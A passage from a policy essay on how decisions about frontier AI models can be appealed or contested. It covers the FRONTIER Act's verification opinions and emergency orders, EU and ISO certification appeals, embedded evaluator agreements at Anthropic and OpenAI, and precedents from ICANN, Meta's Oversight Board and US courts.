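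An adverse opinion does not bar Corvid from releasing Rook or continuing to sell it, so the drafters may have thought an appeal unnecessary. But Corvid could lose the state hospital contract because of the opinion, and an injured person's lawyer might show the opinion to a jury.

Corvid might be able to sue the IVO for breach of contract if the IVO had done careless work. The bill's immunity covers claims over a catastrophe, so it probably would not cover a claim over lost business. A careless IVO could therefore face more legal risk from wrongly failing Rook than from wrongly passing it, so a well-advised IVO would exclude claims over lost business in its contract.

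The government might also be able to give adverse opinions more force indirectly. Large developers would have to comply with their own safety frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. If those requirements included a promise not to release a model after an adverse opinion, a developer that broke the promise would be breaking the law. Developers would surely challenge such a requirement, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's rulemaking power as "narrow".

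Trahan's planned rewrite of the bill would be more direct, allowing federal officials to order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This seems close to what Fathom asked for when it urged Congress to let the government act before a catastrophe was imminent. But an IVO's opinion would then be the natural basis for a binding order, and a developer should be able to appeal before having to comply.

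The bill also leaves the public poorly informed about how a dispute ends. Corvid must publish the regular assessment report, but the publication clause does not cover the IVO's later opinion on the fixes or a supplemental report in which an IVO withdraws an earlier favourable finding. If the IVO approved Rook in March and withdrew its approval in June, hospitals might not learn of this until the next regular report in September. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the supplemental report. The hospitals could protect themselves with a purchase contract that requires Corvid to forward any such report within a day.

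#### Repeating the assessment

The Under Secretary may at any time require Corvid to obtain a new assessment, or require an IVO to prepare one. The purpose may be to reproduce earlier findings, to check whether Corvid has made the recommended fixes, or to monitor a significant change in risk. Corvid can ask for a repeat assessment, but neither it nor anyone else has a right to one.

The bill sets no deadline for the new assessment and does not specify which report prevails if the two disagree. Suppose the first IVO puts Rook's chance of causing a disaster at 1 in 200, which fails the bill's benefits test, and the second puts it at 1 in 300, which passes. The second report would show only that honest estimates vary, which doesn't prove the first IVO wrong. The government would have both reports on file, and Corvid would quote the more favorable one. Regulations could require the two IVOs to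 explain in writing which piece of evidence they weigh differently, so that someone could test it.

#### Disputed redactions

The FRONTIER Act has a more complete procedure for redactions. A developer may remove material from the public version of an IVO's report only where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or privacy. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general may request a review of a redaction they think is too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full report in private.

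This partly answers Lilian Edwards's worry that redaction will be a political and commercial question, because someone other than the developer can see what was redacted. But the Under Secretary may be ruling on their own complaint. Researchers, journalists and customers cannot request a review themselves and would have to persuade an attorney general to request one for them. An IVO whose criticism has been redacted can do more, because it may refer any violation of the bill's verification rules to the Attorney General.

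The procedure is also slow compared with a launch. If Corvid publishes on 31 March and a state attorney general objects on 10 April, the ruling could come as late as 10 May. The bill provides no similar review of the annual compliance audit, although the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of whatever the developer publishes.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce may issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use on finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can issue the provisional order without notice, giving written reasons for doing so.

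The order takes effect as soon as Corvid receives it. If Corvid waits until the last moment to object, the calendar looks like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Corvid receives the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and rule |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has already replaced it |

The provisional order also ends seven days after the Secretary's ruling, if that comes sooner. If Corvid applied on day 1, it would get a ruling by day 31, and the provisional order would end by day 38. A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on day 42 would run until day 132. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make a new finding each time, based on the current facts.

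An order can cover only some of a model's uses. The Secretary could stop Rook from answering questions about pathogens while letting hospitals use it to schedule appointments. This is a sensible approach during a dispute, provided Corvid's safeguards can reliably separate the two uses. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

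#### The Secretary hears the objection

The Secretary who issued the order also decides whether Corvid's objection to it succeeds. A hearing officer may run the hearing, but the Secretary picks that officer. This arrangement is probably constitutional, since the Supreme Court in *Withrow v. Larkin* let a medical board judge doctors it had investigated, but it still looks bad. The Secretary must send Congress a copy of the order within three days, so by the time of the hearing the Secretary will have told Congress that Rook is dangerous and will not want to retract that claim.

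Two rules help Corvid. The Secretary must hand over all the information the order is based on, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but in federal contracting, where the same phrase is used for suspending a contractor, it means only enough information to support a reasonable belief, so the Secretary's burden may be light. The bill states no exception to the disclosure duty for classified material. A Secretary whose best evidence came from intelligence agencies might have to choose between disclosing it and defending the order without it.

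An official from another agency could hear the objection instead, within the same 30 days. The Secretary could still act quickly but would no longer decide whether the action was justified.

A late ruling would favour Corvid. If Corvid had applied for a hearing and the Secretary had not ruled by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could replace it. The Secretary could issue another provisional order only if the facts had materially changed.

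The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November, has a similar default. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to let the National Security Agency evaluate covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline.

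The default is easier to defend for an emergency order, which may interrupt a product that hospitals already use, than for a first release. In either case, an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through by being slow. A single 15-day extension, which the agency's head would have to justify to Congress, would reduce that risk without allowing endless delay.

#### Getting to court

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., may review an emergency order, and normally only once it is final. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit and may overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The judge would ask whether the Secretary considered the evidence and explained the decision sensibly. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The losing side would have 30 days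 after the judgment to appeal.

As an exception, courts could at any time hear a claim that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. Corvid could therefore go to court early to argue that nobody should judge their own order, but not to argue that the order rested on a faulty test.

If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would decide whether the evidence had justified it. If Rook earns $4 million a day, Corvid could lose $180 million over 45 days without a ruling. Keeping courts out makes sense in the first week of an emergency, when delay could be fatal, but much less once the danger has passed. Corvid should at least be able to ask a court afterwards to declare the order unjustified, which would discourage careless orders without slowing urgent ones.

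A developer might also face orders from two departments. According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. If Congress passed both bills without coordinating them, a developer would probably spend the first days of an emergency disputing which department had authority.

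### Appeals in Europe and under international standards

The EU's AI Act treats certified systems and general-purpose models separately. For some high-risk uses, such as certain biometric systems, the developer needs a certificate from a "notified body", a certifier designated by a member state. A notified body that suspends or withdraws a certificate must give reasons, and Article 44 requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. But the article does not specify who may appeal, to whom, by when or under what standard. National law and the certifiers' own rules will have to settle that.

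Appeals may not arise for some time. The British Standards Institution began piloting an assessment for high-risk biometric AI in October. It had not yet become a notified body, and its rival DEKRA had not announced a designation, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk biometric systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

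Many certifiers already follow ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for bodies that certify products. Its 2012 edition requires the certifier to explain a refusal and to have a documented process for complaints and appeals. Someone who took no part in the original certification must decide the appeal or approve the decision, and that person must not have worked for or advised the client in the previous two years. The two-year rule would exclude the engineer who wrote Corvid's pathogen quiz, but California's 12-month rule would not.

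The standard's rules on appeals have two limitations. First, the certifier handles the whole appeal itself, with no fixed deadline for a decision. Second, only the supplier of the certified product can appeal, by asking the certifier to reconsider its decision. An objection from anyone else is a "complaint". The certifier must look into a complaint and decide how to resolve it, but the student who made it has no right to have Rook's certificate reconsidered.

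The European Commission directly oversees general-purpose models, including frontier models, so developers dispute its decisions instead of a certifier's. The Commission must state the exact grounds for any measure, and before taking it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

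The Court's power over fines is much wider than an American court's power over an emergency order. Corvid could argue that a €15 million fine was too high, though the Court could increase it instead. For decisions other than fines, such as an order to restrict a model, the EU's courts check whether the Commission acted lawfully. Developers generally have about two months to sue, and the decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

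### Complaining about the certifier itself

An outsider who can't challenge a certificate may be able to challenge the body that issued it. Under Article 37 of the AI Act, the Commission must investigate when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. It can ask the member state to suspend or withdraw the body's designation, and if the member state does not act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself.

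Similarly, the final text of California's SB 813 on GovBuddy requires a state agency to develop procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their designation. The procedures must take account of material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, failures to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

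The law leaves the agency to decide who may complain, how quickly it must respond and how the accused IVO may defend itself. It also doesn't address the audits a suspended IVO has already signed. Under EU law, if a notified body loses its designation, certificates it issued improperly must be withdrawn, but a sound certificate can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the system. California could copy this rule so that hospitals using Rook would not lose a valid audit because the IVO had mishandled a different client.

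A complaint about the certifier is poorly suited to disputing one certificate, because the student would have to show that the organization was incompetent when she only knows that it missed one dangerous ability. Such complaints work best when several people report similar failures, so the agency should record them even when no single complaint justifies a suspension.

### Hardly anyone can contest an approval

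The developer has a strong reason to fight an unfavourable decision and usually some way to do it. People who might suffer from a mistaken approval often don't know who they are yet, and the rules give them little to work with if they do:

| Decision | If it goes against the developer | If it favours the developer |
|---|---|---|
| IVO opinion under the FRONTIER Act | The developer can reply to the same IVO | Outsiders have no right of challenge |
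| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Hearing, then court review of a final order | Nobody has a stated right to contest a refusal to issue one |
| EU notified body's certificate | Appeal procedure | Unclear for outsiders, who can at least question the body's competence |
| European Commission fine | Court of Justice | Companies that build on the model can complain to the AI Office about a breach |
| Certificate under ISO/IEC 17065 | Appeal | Complaint |
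| SB 813 audit | No appeal in the statute | No appeal, but the state may suspend the IVO |

American courts are unlikely to fill this gap. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. If the Secretary read the student's evidence and decided against an emergency order, a court would probably not review that decision.

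One-sided appeals can shift the results even if everyone is honest. Suppose again that five IVOs would each assess Rook in good faith, and that three would fail it and two would pass it. The government assigns one at random. Each appeal goes to another of the five, also at random, which decides afresh, and anyone who can appeal does:

| Who may appeal | Rook's chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% |
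| Corvid, once | 70% |
| Corvid, twice | 90% |
| Corvid against a refusal, or an outsider against an approval, once | 40% |

A single appeal that only Corvid can use raises Rook's chance of approval by 30 percentage points, even though no one learns anything new. Letting outsiders appeal too removes the whole advantage. A stricter standard of review would also remove it, because all five honest verdicts would stand if the second IVO could overturn only clear mistakes.

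A certifier might face months of argument with a rich company's lawyers after each refusal, but receive thanks after an approval. Over time, even a conscientious assessor might begin to demand more evidence for refusing a certificate than for granting one.

The asymmetry has a reasonable defence. A refusal immediately costs an identifiable company money, whereas an approval may never hurt anybody, and anyone it does hurt may be able to sue the developer. Allowing challenges to approvals would also let rivals harass each other. But a lawsuit after a catastrophe is a poor substitute for correcting the certificate beforehand, especially if the developer can't pay for all the harm.

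### Giving approvals a second look

#### Letting outsiders appeal

Patent law shows that outside appeals can work. Anyone may oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant. People oppose only a few percent of patents, but historically roughly two-thirds of decided cases have ended with the patent revoked or narrowed. This suggests that outsiders with a stake can find mistakes the patent office missed. It doesn't mean that most patents are bad, because opponents probably pick the weakest ones.

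The Constitution would limit who could sue under an American scheme. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot let people sue in federal court over a violation of the law unless they have a concrete injury of their own. The student might not qualify, although a hospital that had bought Rook might. Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by letting outsiders appeal to a review panel instead of a court.

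Outsiders who appeal should have to identify a broken rule or present evidence the certifier had not considered, to discourage harassment. Filing an appeal should not automatically suspend the certificate, because Corvid's competitors could then use appeals to delay its launches. The panel would also need to read the full assessment, because an outsider who has seen only a redacted copy may ask about something the certifier tested but redacted.

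#### Publishing dissents

An assessor who disagreed with a colleague's approval could tell outsiders where to look for problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel reviews it, and the employee can ask the agency to publish the opinion. An AI certifier could likewise publish a dissent alongside its verdict, without letting the dissenter block the certificate.

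The FRONTIER Act may already require something close to this. The IVO's lead assessor must certify that the report omits no material information, and a senior tester's belief that Rook is dangerous seems material. The bill should make the requirement explicit, since a lead assessor could easily regard a staff disagreement as settled once the team had voted. Dissents would still depend on people willing to write them, and an IVO might respond by hiring people who rarely disagree.

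#### Re-assessing at random

Random re-assessment doesn't require a complaint. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies would need an IVO under the bill. With a report on each company every six months, there would be about ten reports a year, so repeating one in five would add about two assessments. An IVO with two clients would issue four reports a year and have about a 60% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

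The re-checks in Gujarat support this idea for the parts of an assessment that produce a count. For the rest, a second team could read the first team's reasoning. The bill may already let the Under Secretary order this, but it allows only those repeat assessments that the Under Secretary "determines necessary". A developer might argue that choosing an assessment by lot is not the same as determining that a repeat is necessary. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence to the bill that allows selection by lot.

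#### Using a technical panel

A technical panel would be better suited than a judge to resolving disputes over facts. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels, but only to advise on granting and revoking IVO licences. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts has a broader role. It can alert the AI Office to a general-purpose model that may pose systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate. Congress could similarly let the FRONTIER Act's panels examine disputed certificates.

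Finding panel members without ties to a developer or an IVO would be hard but probably possible. Somebody has to know how to get the most out of Rook, but not every member needs to have worked at a frontier company. A university microbiologist can judge whether Rook's laboratory advice works, and a statistician can judge whether the sample is large enough.

Suppose the student reports her discovery to the IVO in June, and the IVO answers that Rook passed every test in the standard. The second look produces the same result, so she takes her evidence to a panel of three. The panel lets the hospitals keep using Rook for appointments but suspends its use for laboratory questions. It then has 20 amateurs attempt a harmless procedure with Rook's help and 20 without it. If 14 succeed with Rook and 3 without, the panel can find as fact that Rook provides substantial help.

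The panel should not decide how much help is acceptable, because that is a dispute about the standard, which its writers should settle. They would have a deadline, perhaps 60 days, and the restriction would remain until then. If the amateurs did no better with Rook, the panel would lift the restriction and publish the result, and the student would owe Corvid nothing unless she had acted dishonestly.

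## Certification by private agreement

Before the panel can test the student's evidence about Rook, someone must have the power to create it and make Corvid obey it. Most outside checks on frontier AI in 2026 had no such authority behind them. They depended on company policies, a pledge signed at the White House, and contracts between developers and the evaluators they invited.

A constitution or statute gives a certifier four things that a private arrangement has to find elsewhere:

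- a text that the parties cannot rewrite;
- a named decision-maker;
- a right to complain;
- a court bound to hear the complaint.

All four were in place in Otero County. The commissioners could not rewrite the election law that named them, and the secretary of state could ask a court to make them sign. Mike Pence could not have amended the constitutional text on electoral votes either, but frontier developers can rewrite most of the rules that bind them.

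### Promises that their authors can change

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by Mowshowitz on the thezvi blog, includes this change in a critic's list of grievances against the company. Dario Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's SB 53.

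Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, less careful companies may still build equally dangerous models. The new policy also committed Anthropic to regular Risk Reports, which outsiders can criticize. But the earlier policy let Anthropic's board change the text after consulting a trust the company had set up. The board could therefore remove the promise without breaking a rule, and a compliance auditor could have passed Anthropic both before and after the change.

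US consumer law offers little help. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, but a company that announces its new policy before acting on it probably hasn't deceived anyone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September, has a different gap. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so this is a compliance audit. Under the Accord, an auditor could approve Corvid's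 300-question quiz without assessing whether it was a suitable test.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies will instead meet to set standards themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord imposes no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Calling the Accord a "constitution" overstates its force, because its signatories can abandon it whenever they like.

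Suppose Corvid signs the Accord and its auditor reports that the company's monitors miss half of all attacks. The board committee is supposed to make sure somebody fixes this. If the committee does nothing, the Accord gives the auditor, the government and the hospitals no way to complain. Corvid's shareholders might sue, as Boeing's did, but they would be suing over their own losses.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

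In his September proposal, Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei's pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), cites the supervisors that governments sometimes place inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison fails because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

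*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work.

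Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, of which METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The published terms for three of these arrangements differ a good deal:

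| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
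| Publication | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| If they disagree | METR can question a redaction in public | Apollo can explain how limits affected its conclusions | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a board committee |

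METR's terms are the best of the three. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR needs no prior approval to publish on risks, incidents and safety practices. The OpenAI terms fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends.

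Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. The evaluators may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The paper calls such disclosure rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential. Disclosing a refusal helps readers judge how much to trust a report, but it doesn't tell them what the employee knew.

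Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

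OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as support for the company's commitments under the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the announcement omits Altman's stronger September pledge. OpenAI could therefore meet the weaker promise while letting the stronger one lapse, and no outsider had a contractual right to what the stronger one added.

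#### Who counts as independent

Developers choose their own evaluators, and can choose companies they already do business with. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet this criterion because it is so large, but it would not meet the one proposed in an open letter from a group of evaluators, which rules out any other significant commercial business between evaluator and developer.

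OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, which makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than a certifier. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

#### A disagreement that nobody can settle

METR's November work at Anthropic began before the embedded programme, and Sam McCandlish described the two as separate. Still, the November work is the best evidence of what a well-placed private evaluator can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,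 research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the August report understated how fast research was accelerating.

Shortly before its planned share sale, Anthropic let METR publish all this, which is a point in favour of the arrangement. METR was also free to disclose that Anthropic had made heavy redactions. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

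Both reasons may be sound, but the company that benefits from a redaction also decides whether it is justified, and whether the threshold has been crossed. METR can publish a contrary opinion, but doing so triggers no duty under Anthropic's policy.

### The Trust and the Committee

Each company has an internal body that is meant to resist commercial pressure. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic described the Trust's rules in 2023, and the Committee's present role dates mainly from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025:

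| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who elect their successors | The Foundation's board |
| Who can remove | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | The Foundation's board |
| Main power | Elects some, and eventually most, of Anthropic's directors | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
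| Who can change the rules | Usually the trustees together with the board or shareholders | The Foundation's board, within limits agreed with two states |

The Trust can replace the people who run Anthropic but has no power to rule on a safety assessment. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic reasonably calls this a failsafe for an experimental structure, but its 2023 description did not give the size of the majority. Selling shares to the public would change who those shareholders are. The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms, but the general public cannot.

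The Committee is closer to a certifier because it can halt a model's release. Its firmest support comes from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. In return for their agreement, OpenAI promised, among other things, that the Committee would keep this power. The Foundation's board still chooses the Committee's members, and most of that board's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, although the Committee's chair did not.

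Under Transluce's agreement, the evaluator can bring disputes over access or redactions to the Committee, which receives the unredacted findings. This was perhaps the closest thing to a right of complaint in frontier AI in 2026. However, only the evaluator can use it, and the directors who would hear the complaint oversee the company it is about.

### Substitutes for higher law

Private parties can make some promises hard to break. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, lets a company give a special class of shares a veto over changes to its charter. Corvid could issue one such share to a safety nonprofit and require the nonprofit's consent before changing who certifies Rook, or how. The veto would apply only to actions the charter lists, so the charter would also have to list mergers and transfers. Otherwise Corvid could move Rook to a new company whose charter has no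 such veto.

Corvid can use a trust deed to give up control of money. It could give a trustee five years of a certifier's fees, and the trustee would have to spend them as the deed required even if Corvid disliked the first report. A trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiary to complain if the trustee neglects it, so the deed must name someone who can go to court to enforce it.

A contract can give rights to people who did not sign it. If Corvid and its certifier agree to tell hospitals within a day when a certificate lapses, and they intend hospitals to benefit, a hospital can sue to enforce that promise. Companies often include a clause that excludes such rights. Under general US contract law, the two signatories can cancel the right until the hospital has relied on it, accepted it or sued. The contract should therefore forbid them from changing or cancelling it from the start.

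Binding arbitration lets the parties appoint someone to decide their dispute. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court will turn an arbitrator's award into an enforceable judgment without reconsidering whether it was right. It can refuse for only a few reasons, such as corruption, evident bias or arbitrators who exceeded their powers. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties can't expand that list by contract. This helps to settle disputes for good, but a court would probably enforce an award even if the panel had misunderstood a safety test.

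A rich developer could still break its promise and pay for it. Rook earns Corvid $4 million a day. If defying an order to suspend Rook would cost $100 million in lost reputation, Corvid has a financial reason to obey only for the first 25 days. Depositing $200 million with a trustee, to be forfeited if Corvid defies the order, would extend that to 75 days. American courts refuse to enforce sums that look like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of harm, so the contract would have to justify the $200 million as such an estimate.

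### Two private reviewers with a record

#### ICANN's Independent Review Process

ICANN is the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, such as .com. Anyone whom a decision by its board materially affects can ask an outside panel whether the board broke ICANN's own bylaws. In the first case to reach a ruling, the panel decided that its findings were only advisory. ICANN has nevertheless responded to unfavourable rulings, though not always in the way the winner hoped:

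| Domain | What the panel found | What ICANN did next |
|---|---|---|
| .xxx (2010) | The board had not applied its policy neutrally when it rejected the domain | Approved the domain in 2011 |
| .africa (2015) | The board had wrongly stopped one applicant's bid | Resumed the review, rejected the bid and gave the domain to a rival |
| .amazon (2017) | The board had not properly justified rejecting Amazon's bid | Let the bid go ahead in 2019 |
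| .web (2021) | The board had failed to decide a complaint about the auction winner | Decided in the winner's favour in 2023 |

In 2016 ICANN changed its bylaws to make the rulings binding and enforceable in court. Its board also can't weaken the process without approval from groups representing internet users, businesses and governments. ICANN accepted these limits when the US government was about to give up its supervision of the domain system and wanted proof that ICANN would remain accountable. OpenAI was in a similar position when it gave its undertakings to the two attorneys general. Organizations seem most willing to accept lasting limits when they need something from a party that can refuse.

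A binding ruling can still achieve little, because the panels mostly declare that the board broke a rule and send the question back to the same board. In 2023, a losing bidder in the 2016 .web auction began a second review of the board's handling of it. More than five years after the reform, ICANN still had not appointed the standing panel its bylaws required, so parties had to assemble a panel for each case.

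ICANN also required applicants for new domains to give up their right to sue. In the .africa case, the losing applicant had argued that the panel's ruling should bind ICANN because applicants had no access to a court. When the applicant later sued, a California court held it to that position and ruled for ICANN. An AI developer could put the same waiver in its customer terms, and its private review process would then have to be good enough to replace a court.

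#### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions on users' Facebook and Instagram posts. It funded the Board by putting $130 million in an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta chose the trustees and helped choose the Board's first members. Changing the Board's charter requires the agreement of the trustees, the Board and Meta.

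The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless complying would break the law, but its policy recommendations are not binding. By the end of 2021, the Board had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, ruling against Meta in 14. Those rulings show that the Board can disagree with the company that created it, but it hears very few of the appeals people file.

Meta has followed the Board's rulings on posts but not all of its recommendations. In 2021 the Board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but found that Meta's rules did not allow an indefinite one, and Meta replaced it with a two-year suspension. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. By the Board's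 own count, Meta has carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of its recommendations.

The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that exempted prominent users from ordinary enforcement. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech without consulting the Board. The Board criticized the haste, but its charter gave it no power to delay the change. Similarly, a developer could obey every verdict on its models and still rewrite the thresholds used to reach them.

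Restoring or deleting a post costs Meta almost nothing, but Corvid would lose $4 million for each day without Rook. Meta's good record of obeying the Board's binding rulings is therefore weak evidence that a developer would obey a private certifier. Meta's refusal to suspend Hun Sen is probably better evidence of how a developer would respond.

### What American courts add

A court may hear a complaint about a private certifier even without a contract or statute. American judges have long held that some private bodies owe fair procedure to people whose livelihoods depend on them. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), California's highest court applied this duty to an insurer that had dropped a doctor from its list of approved providers. The duty arises only if the insurer is powerful enough to seriously damage the doctor's practice.

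Private college accreditors are a closer parallel, because students can use federal aid only at an accredited college. One accreditor withdrew its approval from a massage school in Missouri. The trial judge examined the evidence afresh, restored the accreditation and awarded the school more than $400,000. In 2015 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeal court, reversed that decision. It held that judges should ask whether the accreditor followed its own rules, acted fairly and had substantial evidence, and should otherwise defer to its expertise.

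If Corvid needed a frontier certificate to sell to hospitals, it could probably demand the same treatment from its certifier. Corvid could challenge a verdict based on a test of the wrong model, but not one based on a debatable estimate of risk. The student who found Rook's dangerous ability would gain little, since these cases protect the applicant for a certificate. Federal law requires a college to try arbitration before suing over lost accreditation, and a similar rule would suit AI certifiers.

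A different constraint, the private nondelegation doctrine, applies if a certifier has legal force. Congress may not give government power to a private body without public supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a revised scheme in which industry boards proposed prices and a government commission decided.

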